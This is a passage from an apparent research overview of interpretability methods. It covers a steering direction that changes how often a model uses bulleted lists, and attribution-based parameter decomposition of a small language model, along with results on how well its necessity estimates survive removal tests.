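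Moving the weights along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to zero. That direction had scored only 0.103, so a low score didn't mean a direction was useless. The test provides little evidence about context. About 40 of the 100 test questions did not call for a list, so with lists in 94% of answers, at least about 34 of those questions got one. At that strength, the direction made lists more common in general, with no sign of a gate.

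### Taking a trained network's parameters apart

Drori's proposal takes its view of "contextually activated computations" from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into parts. In Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey explains that in the first version of the method, the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one part. Sharkey had not decided whether a natural network has a single true decomposition or whether people just prefer the shortest description of it.

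*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is at each position in the text. If the value is 0, removing all or part of that piece should not affect the output, whatever other unnecessary pieces are missing. This value resembles a shard's gate, but it measures the effect of removing a piece, while the gates in the formal models are part of the computation.

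About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Random partial removals of the supposedly unnecessary pieces raised the loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training computation. Searching for the most damaging removals did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. So the claim that the other pieces are unnecessary holds only under weak tests.

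Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. Some pieces appeared to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read. If shards are groups of pieces, one piece may belong to two shards.

The decomposed model was trained to predict text, without rewards, so its pieces satisfy at most the "contextually activated" half of Pope and Turner's definition. Clustering training updates addresses the other half, the pieces' history. Bushnaq and colleagues propose connecting the two in future work by projecting training gradients onto the pieces to see what the model learns at each step. With reinforcement-learning updates, the same measurement could show whether a reward strengthens several influences at once or one at the others' expense.
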